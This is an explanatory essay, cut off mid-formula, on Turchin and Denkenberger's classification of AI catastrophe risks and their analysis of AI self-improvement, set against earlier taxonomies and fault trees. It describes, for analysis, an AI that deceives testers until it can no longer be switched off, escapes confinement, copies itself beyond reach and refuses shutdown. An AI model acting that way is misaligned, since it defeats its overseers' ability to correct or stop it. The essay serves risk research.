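# Classifications of AI catastrophe by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger

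## The authors, their three papers and the ideas they assume

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on human extinction, and David Denkenberger, an American engineer, wrote three papers in 2017 and 2018 about how artificial intelligence (AI) could end civilization. In one they sort the possible disasters by how advanced the AI is and by who or what causes them. In another they analyze the idea of an AI that improves itself. In the third, a book chapter, they argue that any AI with ambitious enough goals would arm itself. All three are works of argument and classification, without experiments, and build on a small body of earlier writing, most of it by researchers in Britain and the United States.

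In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger say that public debate about AI at the time focused mainly on unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligent AI that pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and sacrifices everything else to it. They thought the real range of dangers was much wider and that nobody had mapped it properly.

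### Turchin, Denkenberger and Yampolskiy

Turchin comes from Moscow, where he studied physics and art history at the state university. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile *Alexei Turchin*, he was born in 1973 and has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow from 2010. He also founded Digital Immortality Now, a startup that collects data about people in the hope of one day bringing them back to life. He knew the English-language literature on extinction well and translated some of it into Russian. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists his translations of an essay on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a paper on existential risks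 by Nick Bostrom. He and Denkenberger later cited both works.

Denkenberger came to the study of catastrophic risk through an interest in food. His homepage lists degrees from Pennsylvania State University, Princeton and the University of Colorado at Boulder, where he finished a doctorate in 2010 with a dissertation on a heat exchanger that he patented. In 2011 he read a paper whose author took comfort in the thought that fungi would restore the planet after a catastrophe, and he wondered whether people could survive by eating the mushrooms. That question led to the book he wrote with Joshua Pearce, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), according to *Our History* by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that he helped to set up in 2017. When the AI papers came out, he was also an assistant professor at Tennessee State University and an associate of the Global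 Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group. He now teaches mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand.

How the two met is unclear, but their interests overlapped. Turchin had been writing about how people might survive a global catastrophe in submarines or on islands, and his solo paper *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) cites Denkenberger's research on food. By December 2017 they had a joint preprint, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, which proposed six color codes, from white to purple, for telling the public how serious a risk is. The journal *Futures* published it the next month. They later wrote about global solutions to AI safety with a third author, Brian Patrick Green.

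Turchin seems to have led the work on AI. His name comes first on the title pages, he is the corresponding author of both published papers, and the classification grew out of a map of AI failures that he drew in 2015. Denkenberger's contribution is hard to determine from the texts. They worked on the classification without outside funding and included the usual disclaimer that they did not speak for GCRI or ALLFED.

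Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already published a taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger thank him in all three papers. In the classification, they thank him and Seth Baum of GCRI for "interesting ideas". In the self-improvement paper, they thank him, the chess programmer Sergey Markov, and Eli Sennesh for substantial comments on the draft. In the military AI chapter, they thank him for the idea of writing about the subject. He then edited the book in which that chapter appeared. Because he had proposed the subject himself, his acceptance of the chapter is weaker evidence of outside approval than acceptance by a journal would be.

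### Publication history

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), by Turchin and Denkenberger, was the first of the three papers to take shape. They were already citing it as a 2017 manuscript in their writing on military AI. The archived text is marked as a draft and dated March 2018. Another archived version has the same date and abstract and still uses "we", but lists Turchin as the only author. It is not clear why Denkenberger's name was dropped. A revised and expanded version, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, appeared with a request for comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. *Levels* seems never to have been published in a journal or book, so a citation needs to specify which draft or forum copy it refers to.

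Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* is a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, which Yampolskiy edited for CRC Press in 2018. The authors also put a manuscript online, with a warning that it differs slightly from the printed text.

*Classification* is the only one of the three papers that appeared in a journal. *AI & Society* published it online on 3 May 2018 and in print in 2020 (volume 35, number 1, pages 147 to 163), so some people cite the same paper as Turchin and Denkenberger (2020).

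The order of writing is only approximate, because the authors worked on the papers side by side. The March 2018 draft of *Levels* refers to the military chapter for the goals an AI would develop, and the military chapter refers to *Levels* for how fast an AI could improve. It makes sense to read the three as parts of one project, and a weakness in one can carry over to the others.

### The ideas they took over

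Most of the vocabulary comes from three people. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks* the same year, and a draft had circulated since August 2006. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought much of this thinking together in *Superintelligence* (2014). Turchin and Denkenberger call Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's works canonical and use the account of AI development in them as the baseline.

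To explain the terms, suppose a drug company builds an AI whose only task is to find as many new antibiotics as possible.

**Convergent instrumental goals** are subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal. The company never told its AI to acquire computers or avoid being switched off. But more computers would help it find more antibiotics, and it can't find any while it is off. An AI built to win at chess would have the same reasons to do both. Omohundro called such subgoals "drives". Turchin and Denkenberger list five from Bostrom: preserving itself, keeping its goals from changing, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology, and acquiring more resources. In their own chapter on military AI, they in effect propose a sixth.

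Omohundro's argument doesn't require an AI to have any ill will, though people often take it for a claim about malice. When proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) profiled Turchin, the physicist Stephen Holler objected that an AI only does what its programmers told it to do, so any destruction would probably not be willful. Holler added that an AI that disobeys its orders risks being turned off, which is close to the argument's starting premise that being turned off is bad for nearly any goal.

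The forum version of *Levels* defines **recursive self-improvement** in three steps. An agent improves if it gets better at consistently reaching its goal. It self-improves if it changes itself in order to do so. The process is recursive if the agent makes several such changes and uses the results of earlier ones in later ones. If the company's AI rewrites its search program and finds antibiotics faster, that is self-improvement. If it first makes itself a better programmer and then uses that skill to write a still better version of itself, the self-improvement is recursive.

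Yudkowsky's comparison of the process to a nuclear chain reaction explains why people expected it to be so sudden. If each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of the same size, then a single improvement leads to *k*ⁿ improvements in round *n*. When *k* is 1.1, round 50 produces about 117 improvements, but when *k* is 0.9, the process dies out after a total of about ten. A small difference in *k* can therefore determine whether the process grows explosively or dies out. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that intelligence multiplies the way neutrons do, and much of *Levels* follows from that doubt.

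**Takeoff** is the rise of AI from about human level to far above it. A hard takeoff lasts from days to months, and a soft one lasts years. (In the classification, the authors put a hard takeoff at "days or weeks".) In a hard takeoff, a company's directors might have an AI as good as a competent chemist at one board meeting, and one that surpasses the whole profession by the next. In a soft takeoff, the same rise might take ten years, by which time competitors have similar systems and governments have had time to pass laws. The speed matters to everything else in the papers because it largely determines whether there will be one powerful AI or several.

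**A treacherous turn** is the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative acts against its makers. While the staff can still switch it off, the antibiotic AI passes every safety test, because failing one would end its work. It stops obeying once it has copied itself to computers the staff cannot reach. Good behavior in the laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that the AI will keep obeying when it can no longer be switched off.

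Turchin and Denkenberger are inconsistent about when the turn comes. *Levels* ties it to when an AI concludes that its goal requires it to improve itself. The classification places it when the AI gains the capacity for self-improvement, or later. The military chapter describes an AI that works with its owners all the way to world power and only then turns on them. These are different warnings, because monitoring for early signs of self-modification might catch an AI of the first kind but would do little about the last, whose owners want it to grow stronger.

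**A decisive strategic advantage** is a lead large enough to take over the world. The company's AI would have one if it could disable every army's computers before anyone could respond. Being cleverer than all its rivals would not be enough if they could still bomb its data center. Such a lead does not strictly require superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger cite earlier work by Kaj Sotala on how an AI might gain one without improving itself, and they list this among the possible dangers of quite limited systems.

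A **singleton** is a single decision-maker with effective control of the world. One may emerge when somebody uses such an advantage. If the antibiotic AI now settles every dispute on Earth and nobody can overrule it, it is a singleton. A human world government is also a singleton if it can enforce its decisions everywhere. The term is neutral. In his 2018 solo article, Turchin credits Bostrom with the view that the world needs a singleton to deal with global risks.

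Together, these ideas form the baseline story, in which AI grows steadily more capable until one system becomes able to improve itself. That system then surpasses its rivals by many orders of magnitude and becomes a singleton.

Turchin and Denkenberger's main change is to slow this story down in the middle. They divide the development of AI into three stages, each with subdivisions of its own:

- Narrow AI is strong in some domains and does not improve itself.
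- Young AI is slightly above human level and improves itself, but people or rivals can still stop it.
- Mature AI has gained power over the Earth, and later beyond it.

Turchin and Denkenberger present young AI as their own addition. An AI that is barely ahead of everybody else has to fight for its survival with crude means and little time to plan, while one that is already far stronger can be patient and even gentle. Whether the young stage would last long enough to matter depends on the speed of takeoff. In a very hard takeoff, it might be over in days. Turchin still held the idea in 2021, when he told proto.life that the AI most likely to try to eliminate humanity would be a young one, an adolescent. He thought this would probably not happen within a century, but that it could happen in as little as ten years.

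### What they leave out

In the classification, a global catastrophe means human extinction or the end of civilization. That is narrower than Bostrom's "existential risk", which also covers drastic and lasting damage to humanity's future potential. Turchin notes in his solo article that many people regard eternal totalitarianism as an existential risk in its own right. A permanent world dictatorship that kept everyone alive would not count as a global catastrophe in the classification, as long as civilization went on.

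The authors also exclude "s-risks", meaning suffering on an astronomical scale, such as endless torture by a malevolent AI. They leave out pain inside computer simulations, the distortion of human values, harm to alien civilizations, accidents with self-driving cars, and unemployment, at least as a harm in itself. Unemployment still appears in their table of disasters as an entry for narrow AI, presumably because it could lead to worse outcomes that the table also lists, such as an economy that grows without people or robots that replace humans altogether.

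The authors kept to these limits only in the classification. Their military chapter includes what is, by any ordinary reading, a suffering risk, in which two AIs that both value human life each threaten to torture people unless the other shuts itself down.

Two other omissions limit the list's usefulness. Turchin and Denkenberger did not estimate the disasters' relative probabilities, which they left to future work. They also deliberately omitted some scenarios from their survey of what narrow AI could do because, they say, these might have given terrorists ideas.

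## Earlier lists of AI failures, 2001 to 2017

When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote their classification, people had been listing the ways AI could go wrong for about seventeen years. Most of the lists came from a small group of people who read each other's drafts, so it is often hard to credit an idea to one person. Some lists sort outcomes, others causes, and one remedies, so the same disaster can appear in several of them under different names.

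### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The oldest of these schemes isn't mainly about AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a paper he first wrote in 2001, sorted threats by what would become of humanity's long-term potential. He cared especially about whether people would ever reach "posthumanity", a stage far beyond present human abilities. He had four categories:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster, such as an all-out nuclear war.
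- In a crunch, people survive but never reach the posthuman stage, perhaps because civilization collapses after using up the easily mined coal and oil it would need to rebuild.
- In a shriek, a posthuman world does arrive, but it is a very narrow and poor version of what was possible. One uploaded human mind might take over and arrange everything to suit itself.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value, for instance because evolution wears them away.

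AI appears under two of these headings. In Bostrom's example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Under shrieks, he lists a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. The same programming mistake could cause either outcome, so the scheme is more useful for judging how bad a disaster would be than for preventing one. Most shrieks and whimpers fall outside Turchin and Denkenberger's narrower definition of "global catastrophe".

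Bostrom also ranked the bangs roughly by probability, mainly to start a discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in.

The next list, Yudkowsky's (2003) *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, was a joke. In some role-playing games, as *AI Alignment Critical Failure Table* explains, a player who fails very badly at something rolls dice to find out which catastrophe follows. Yudkowsky's table is for people who try to build a benevolent AI and fail badly. The player rolls three ten-sided dice and looks up the total, from 3 to 30. On a 13, the AI picks one person by fair lottery to become absolute ruler of the world. On a 16, it explodes and injures anyone within 30 meters. On a 17, it announces that tiny machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, but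 nothing happens after that. Totals of 16 and 17 are the most likely, each with a probability of 7.5%, and their outcomes are among the mildest.

The table's entries are ordered only by dice roll, but in most of them the AI is trying to do something for people and has misunderstood what they want. A few entries are not very funny. On a roll of 22, everything works, but the people the AI imagined while learning about society were conscious and died when it stopped thinking about them.

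In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky made a more serious distinction, between philosophical and technical failures. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but their goal was wrong. His example is a group of idealists who program an AI to bring about communism because they sincerely believe it will make people happy. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does. His example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, which its recognizer would classify as happiness.

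Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered a draft of the chapter. He said that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training a system through rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. This objection is to Yudkowsky's example, and the distinction between philosophical and technical failure could hold without it. But the distinction isn't clean, because Yudkowsky called the communist AI a philosophical failure and then blamed it on a lack of technical knowledge. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger still included the smiling faces example in their table, as the "smile maximizer".

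In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed failures specific to AI, focusing on those that would leave no chance of a second attempt. He sorted them by what the AI does with its goal. In "perverse instantiation", it fulfils the goal in a way its makers never intended, for example by paralyzing people's faces into permanent grins when told to make them smile. In "infrastructure profusion", it converts everything within reach into equipment for pursuing the goal, as the solar-system calculator did in his 2002 paper. "Mind crime" means creating conscious minds inside the computer and mistreating them, which is similar to number 22 in Yudkowsky's table.

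In their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy classified remedies rather than failures. They grouped proposals for reducing the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, by whether the safeguard would be in society, in outside constraints on the AI, or in the AI's own design. A review board that can block dangerous research belongs to the first group. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that such a board might misjudge how risky a project was, or never hear about a secret one.

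### Yampolskiy's grid

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies dangerous AIs by how they became dangerous. He sorts them by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause, which can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, or changes the AI made to itself. This gives eight categories, and he found at least one case for each. All the cases below are his.

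| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds robot soldiers | A hacker reverses one sign in the goal, and an AI meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Developers base an AI on the uploaded brain of a person nobody has vetted | An AI that reads its user's thoughts carries out the user's nightmares |
| Environment | Astronomers receive an AI in a signal from space and run it | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the AI friendly |
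| Independently | An AI acquires goals of its own while improving itself | An AI behaves well for years and then takes over |

Yampolskiy thought the top row mattered most. Most safety researchers worried about poor design, and skeptics could answer that the flaws they feared might never appear in a real system. That answer doesn't work against someone who wants the AI to do harm and who can also build in every other kind of fault on purpose. Yampolskiy saw little hope of stopping such people once AI was widespread. He wrote that a benevolent singleton might manage it but would very likely fail.

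He acknowledged that a fault can enter both before and after deployment and that many problems fit more than one cell of the grid, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. For an AI that keeps rewriting itself, he called the line between before and after deployment "very blurry". The treacherous AI in the bottom right-hand cell is also hard to place, because it takes over after deployment but may have had that goal from the start.

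The grid also doesn't show how much each cell matters. As *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes, Yampolskiy meant to cover every path regardless of how likely or severe it was. A robot army and a hostile program from outer space therefore each get a cell. To fill the cell for surroundings before deployment, Yampolskiy had to suggest that someone might compile "junk" DNA and find that it runs as an AI. A grid helps its author find cases he would otherwise miss, but it can also lead him to include some that hardly deserve the space.

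The scheme lasted partly because it was simple. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification by cause. The repository drew on the workshop version, Yampolskiy (2016), so the same scheme is cited under two dates.

Yampolskiy believed this was the first systematic classification of the pathways to malevolent AI, but in the same abstract he cited earlier work by Turchin on what AIs might do wrong at different stages of their development. He also thanked Turchin, Baum and Barrett for comments on a draft. He credited Turchin's map for several of the dangers he discussed, including an AI that kills people to simplify its model of the world and an AI whose internal parts fight one another. Turchin had therefore influenced the paper whose grid he and Denkenberger later described as a lower-resolution version of their own.

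### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of GCRI used fault trees, a method from engineering that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces to the nuclear industry. An analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards to the events that could produce it. Logic gates join the events. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one.

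Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which a journal printed the following year, put a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI at the top of their tree. Below it they placed six conditions, all of which must hold:

- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- People create a "seed AI" that is able to start the process.
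- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

If any of these is false, this particular catastrophe can't happen. Most of the detail is further down, often under OR gates. For example, people could create a seed AI by designing one from scratch or by copying a human brain into a computer.

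Barrett and Baum deliberately gave no probabilities, because they thought many of them too uncertain. A small tree with invented numbers shows what one could do with them. Take the antibiotic AI from the previous section, and suppose that it causes a catastrophe only if it escapes from the laboratory and has unsafe goals:

- Catastrophe (AND)
  - The AI escapes (OR)
    - It tricks a guard: 10%
    - It finds a flaw in the network: 20%
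  - Its goals are unsafe: 50%

If the two escape routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the AI has a 28% chance of escaping. If escape is also independent of the AI's goals, the chance of catastrophe is 0.28 × 0.5, or 14%.

Suppose the company can make only one improvement. Halving the chance of a network flaw lowers the total to 9.5%, because the AI can still trick the guard. Halving the chance of unsafe goals lowers it to 7%, because every route to catastrophe requires them. A list with the entries "tricks a guard", "network flaw" and "unsafe goals" would contain the same dangers, but the company couldn't use it to make this comparison. Even without numbers, the tree shows which combinations are enough for disaster, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The two here are unsafe goals with a tricked guard and unsafe goals with a network flaw.

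The weak point is the assumption that the conditions are independent. An AI with unsafe goals has more reason to escape. Suppose it escapes 40% of the time when its goals are unsafe and 16% of the time when they are safe. The overall chance of escape is still 28%, but the chance of catastrophe is now 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Multiplying many probabilities together without checking for such links can give a figure that is far too low.

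Barrett and Baum also marked where in the tree possible remedies might work, drawing heavily on Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Besides review boards, the remedies include AI safety research, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up, confining the AI, and using other AIs to police it. Safety research alone connects to the tree at 30 points, covering three approaches to making goals safe (mathematical proof, training the AI as it grows, and anything else), five ways each could fail, and two times at which each failure could occur. Two of the five ways resemble Yudkowsky's pair. A "theory failure" can mean choosing a goal that turns out to be unsafe, and an "implementation failure" can be a coding error.

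In some places they didn't know which gate to use, so they drew one marked "AND/OR?". For example, developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before takeoff, by careful design, or during takeoff, by correcting it as it grows. If either method is enough by itself, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the gate is an AND. If safety requires both methods, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. If we invent a 50% chance of failure for each method and again assume independence, the goals turn out unsafe 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate. I think these uncertain gates are the most useful part of the paper, because they show where a disagreement between experts would change the answer.

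It is also easy to choose the wrong logic gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff *or* the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they say that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. The second version makes more sense, because an AI that never takes off needs no further containment.

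Their tree covers only one scenario, in which an AI improves itself, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out dangers such as an AI virus that disables power stations. Turchin and Denkenberger covered far more dangers, but without gates to show how they combine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds a similar drawback in more recent descriptive work on AI catastrophe, which is hard to use for setting priorities among remedies or deciding how much risk to accept.

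### Torres, Sotala and Turchin's 2015 map

The 2018 classification also drew on the philosopher Émile Torres, who sorted catastrophes by the intentions of the people behind them. Torres called an accident an "error" and the work of someone who wants to kill everybody a "terror". Turchin and Denkenberger illustrated the first with the Uber safety driver who wasn't watching the road when a self-driving car crashed in 2018, and the second with a doomsday cult. They added two kinds of human behavior they thought were missing: risking everyone's safety for personal gain, and getting caught in an arms race that nobody wants.

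In work from 2016 and 2017, Sotala sorted the ways an AI could gain power and argued that it doesn't need a hard takeoff. It could also gain a decisive advantage through a soft takeoff, as part of a group, or without improving itself at all. An earlier paper of his, which Barrett and Baum cite, suggests how a group might do this. An AI that is worse than people at most things might still be very good at breaking into other computers, copying itself onto them and coordinating the copies.

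The 2018 classification developed directly from Turchin's 2015 map. He showed it in Russian to a LessWrong group in Moscow that June and posted it in English the next month as *A Map*. Some of its ideas were his own, but he said that most came from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, the blog of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and a Russian blog called hitthelimit.

Turchin sorted the failures by the level the AI has reached. It can fail before it starts to improve itself, during takeoff while it is breaking out of confinement, or after it has taken over the world. In the last case, its goals may be hostile, or friendly but flawed. It may also stop for technical or philosophical reasons. The abstract of the 2018 paper repeats this sequence almost word for word, so half of the later grid was already in place. In 2015, Turchin called failure before self-improvement unlikely,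 but three years later he and Denkenberger gave narrow AI its own section and said that researchers had neglected it.

The post also discusses Goertzel's suggestion that an AI would acquire bad goals before it begins to improve itself, which would give people a short time to notice them while the AI was still too weak to hide them. Turchin replied that many goals look harmless until the AI pursues them on a large scale. For example, a thousand paperclips are useful, but 10³⁰ would be an existential risk. There may therefore be no bad goal to notice in the early stages, because nobody has yet seen what happens when a powerful AI pursues an ordinary one.

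Turchin's most unusual entry was AI halting. An anonymous writer had argued in hitthelimit that a sufficiently powerful AI would finish any task in a finite time and then stop. Turchin recognized that many goals have no end, but he thought an AI might stop for other reasons. For example, it could conclude that facts never imply what it ought to do. He wrote that pain and instinct keep people going despite that thought, but an AI with access to its own code could reduce its goals to zero. He admitted that some of this reasoning was simplistic. A reader added that halting would be dangerous even if the AI were friendly, because it might by then be running all the machines.

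Turchin wrote in a companion post on remedies, *AGI Safety Solutions Map*, that he liked maps because any system of categories creates "free cells", which one can then come up with new ideas to fill. It is hard to say how many dangers this method turned up. An American futurist site reprinted the failure map in 2015 under a title about 55 ways to be obliterated. The 2018 abstract mentions several dozen scenarios, and Turchin estimated in a March 2019 forum comment that people could then imagine around 100 failures. The total depends heavily on how finely one divides them, so the increase from 55 to 100 doesn't mean that anyone had discovered 45 new dangers.

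### The gaps they saw

Turchin and Denkenberger gave a statistical reason for wanting a complete list. Bayesian reasoning divides probability among a set of hypotheses, so a hypothesis that nobody has written down gets none. They thought three groups of risks needed more attention: risks from early AI (including viruses that contain some narrow AI), wars between AIs, and the halting of a very advanced AI that the world depends on.

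None of these subjects was entirely new. Yampolskiy had warned of "artificially intelligent" viruses in 2012, and he quoted that passage again in his taxonomy. He also wrote there that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous, citing Turchin's map. Halting was in the map too. So Turchin was largely asking other researchers to take up subjects he had already raised.

Turchin and Denkenberger also complained of "orphaned" risks, which somebody had once described but researchers no longer discussed. They suggested that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some are neglected because rival groups of researchers are in conflict. They didn't name the risks or the groups in their introduction, so the complaint is hard to check. Wars between AIs may be one example, since Yampolskiy gave them only one sentence in his conclusions and no cell in his grid.

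## Levels of self-improvement, 2017 to 2018, and the record since

Most people who listed AI disasters assumed that an AI could get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In *Levels*, Turchin and Denkenberger tried to work out how (one archived copy lists only Turchin as author). They complained that people used the phrase "self-improving AI" as "magic words" that explained everything. They argued that an AI could improve many separate things about itself. Each would soon run into diminishing returns, but the small gains could multiply into an enormous one. If so, an AI could become very dangerous without the chain reaction that Yudkowsky described, and without ever getting better at improving itself.

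### Seven things to improve

The model represents an AI as a stack of parts, with hardware at the bottom and the final goal at the top. Above the stack are things outside the program that also make it more effective. For each of these parts and outside factors, the table gives one example and Turchin and Denkenberger's guess of how many times more powerful the AI could become.

| What changes | Example | Guessed gain |
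|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The AI installs itself on more computers | 1,000 to millions |
| Learning | It trains a neural network on a large amount of data | Millions |
| Code | It rewrites its core program | 100 |
| Goal system | It changes the subgoals that serve its final goal | 1,000 |
| Outside resources | It gets money and hires a programmer | 1,000 |
| Number of AIs | It runs many copies of itself as a research institute | 1,000 |
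| People and machines together | Google's staff use neural networks to design neural networks | 1,000 |

Most of these have sublevels, about 30 in all. Faster processors, for instance, might make an early AI only two to five times better, while specialized AI chips might add another factor of 100 or more. Debugging its code might double its power, and writing new subprograms might increase it tenfold. Some of the largest gains come from very little information, such as a password that lets the AI out of its computer, which could multiply its power by thousands.

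The authors called these numbers "guestimates". They thought the history of computing gave some support to the figures for hardware and learning, but that the gains from rewriting code were much harder to estimate. They didn't explain why new subgoals should be worth a factor of 1,000.

Changes to the goal system are also the most obviously dangerous, because the AI may keep the wording of its goal but start to interpret it differently. In one of their examples, a robot ordered to remove all spheres from a room classifies its owner's head as a sphere and kills him.

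The last row differs from the others because the self-improving system is a company. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that the biggest progress in AI was already happening inside "self-improving organizations", with Google as the main example. Google built neural networks that could design other networks, and special chips to run them, but people still had to do many of the steps in between. There were also commercial loops, in which better products attracted customers whose data helped train better AI. They thought the speed of human thought limited such loops, but that an AI working with its organization might do better than one that had rebelled. They put this gain under narrow AI, their earliest stage.

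### Evolution and revolution

An AI could make these changes in two ways, which Turchin and Denkenberger call **evolution** and **revolution**. In evolution, it improves smoothly by learning, getting more computers and adding subprograms. In a revolution, it replaces its architecture, its goal system or its "master algorithm", the main principle by which it thinks. For the antibiotic AI from earlier, renting a second data center would be evolution, while replacing its neural network with a design that nobody has run would be a revolution.

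Revolutions bring most of the gains in ability, but the AI has to stop and restart, and it may fail to restart properly or may restart with different goals. An AI with plenty of time would therefore prefer evolution. The authors expected a young AI to risk revolutions because it has to outdo its creators and other AIs quickly. But they also noted that a revolution takes time to prepare and test, so an AI in a great hurry might have to postpone it. They never settled which effect is stronger. This matters to anyone considering threatening to switch an AI off, because the threat could either provoke the riskiest kind of change or leave no time for it.

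An AI confined to an isolated computer has fewer ways to improve itself. It can't buy hardware, it probably can't read the whole internet, and its design may prevent it from changing its own code. Turchin and Denkenberger thought it would do better to work on its rules for thinking, as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did in the early 1980s. Changing these rules requires less testing than writing new code and is less likely to cause a crash. They guessed that learning and better rules could make such an AI 10 to 1,000 times more capable, which might be enough for it to escape.

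It should pursue this only up to a point. As a caution, the authors cite the school of the Russian philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky, which tried to invent a new method of thinking by applying its method to itself. By their account, which they admit is simplified, the school produced an enormous amount of text and very few practical results.

### Telling whether a new version is better

To keep its improvements and discard its mistakes, an AI must be able to tell them apart. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the chess programmer Sergey Markov, who says it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1% better than the old one. They give 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses as a possible result. Playing that many games takes a home computer about a day.

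Such a result wouldn't confirm much. If two equal programs play 10,000 games without draws, the number of wins for either has a standard error of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 50. A score of 5,050 is only one standard error above even, and a program would do at least that well against an identical copy of itself about 16% of the time. A program that wins 50.5% of its games needs to play about 38,000 of them to reach the usual 95% standard, which is 1.96 standard errors. About 10,000 games are enough for a program that wins 51%. Draws would reduce the number of games needed somewhat, because they make the score vary less.

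Correcting the mistake strengthens the argument. The number of games needed to confirm an improvement grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many games. An AI that improves itself in many tiny steps would spend most of its time on tests.

Chess ability is also easy to measure because games have winners. In most work, a single score hides important differences. Turchin and Denkenberger compare an AI that solves ten out of ten fairly hard problems with one that solves nine harder problems and fails badly at the tenth. Their average scores are about the same, but only the first should drive a car, and the second may be the better scientist. Once an AI has passed human level, there are also no problems of known difficulty left to test it on. It could play against copies of itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did in training,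 though Turchin and Denkenberger worry that two very powerful copies might carry their fight into the outside world.

Outside testers have already run short of hard problems. In June, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, but they weren't hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. So far this seems to have been more of a problem for the people checking on AI than for those building it, since a developer can keep improving a model without knowing exactly how good it is.

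### Parent and child

Once the AI has found a change worth making, it needs to make the change in a copy of itself, because a program that alters the step it is running may crash. It can then shut itself down and start the copy in its place, which is risky because the copy may not work, or it can start the copy on another computer and keep running. Turchin and Denkenberger call the old version the parent and the new one the child.

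The problem with the second method is that it creates a second AI. Suppose the antibiotic AI has written a better version of itself. It has to check that the new version is more capable, has no serious bugs, and still has the goal of finding antibiotics. If the new version fails, the original must switch it off, even though it may be the smarter of the two. If it passes, the original is supposed to switch itself off. Either AI might refuse. A bigger improvement is easier for the original to detect, but it also makes the new version harder to control.

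The parent therefore has the same problem with its child that its makers had with it. Companies that develop AI already deal with a milder version of this problem. They train and test a new model while the old one still serves customers, and people decide when to retire the old one. This removes most of the danger of a crash, but the companies still have to find out whether the new model has the right goals.

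The American law professor Peter Salib based a hopeful argument on this difficulty. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argued that an AI able to improve itself could also see that the improved version might not share its goals. Unless it knew how to solve that problem, it would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI.

The argument is strongest against revolutions. It applies less to renting more computers or earning more money, which needn't change an AI's goals but, on Turchin and Denkenberger's account, could already make it dangerous. The argument also covers only what the AI wants, and a company can train a more capable successor regardless.

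### When an AI would hold back

Turchin and Denkenberger describe several ways in which a harmless goal could lead an AI to start improving itself. The goal may have no end, like "improve human conditions". The AI may want to be completely certain of success, or expect somebody to switch it off before it has finished. Against this, it must weigh the danger of destroying itself. For an AI that wants to take over the world and doesn't mind risk, they reduce the choice to an inequality. It will not pursue recursive self-improvement if

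p₁ > p₂ × p₃

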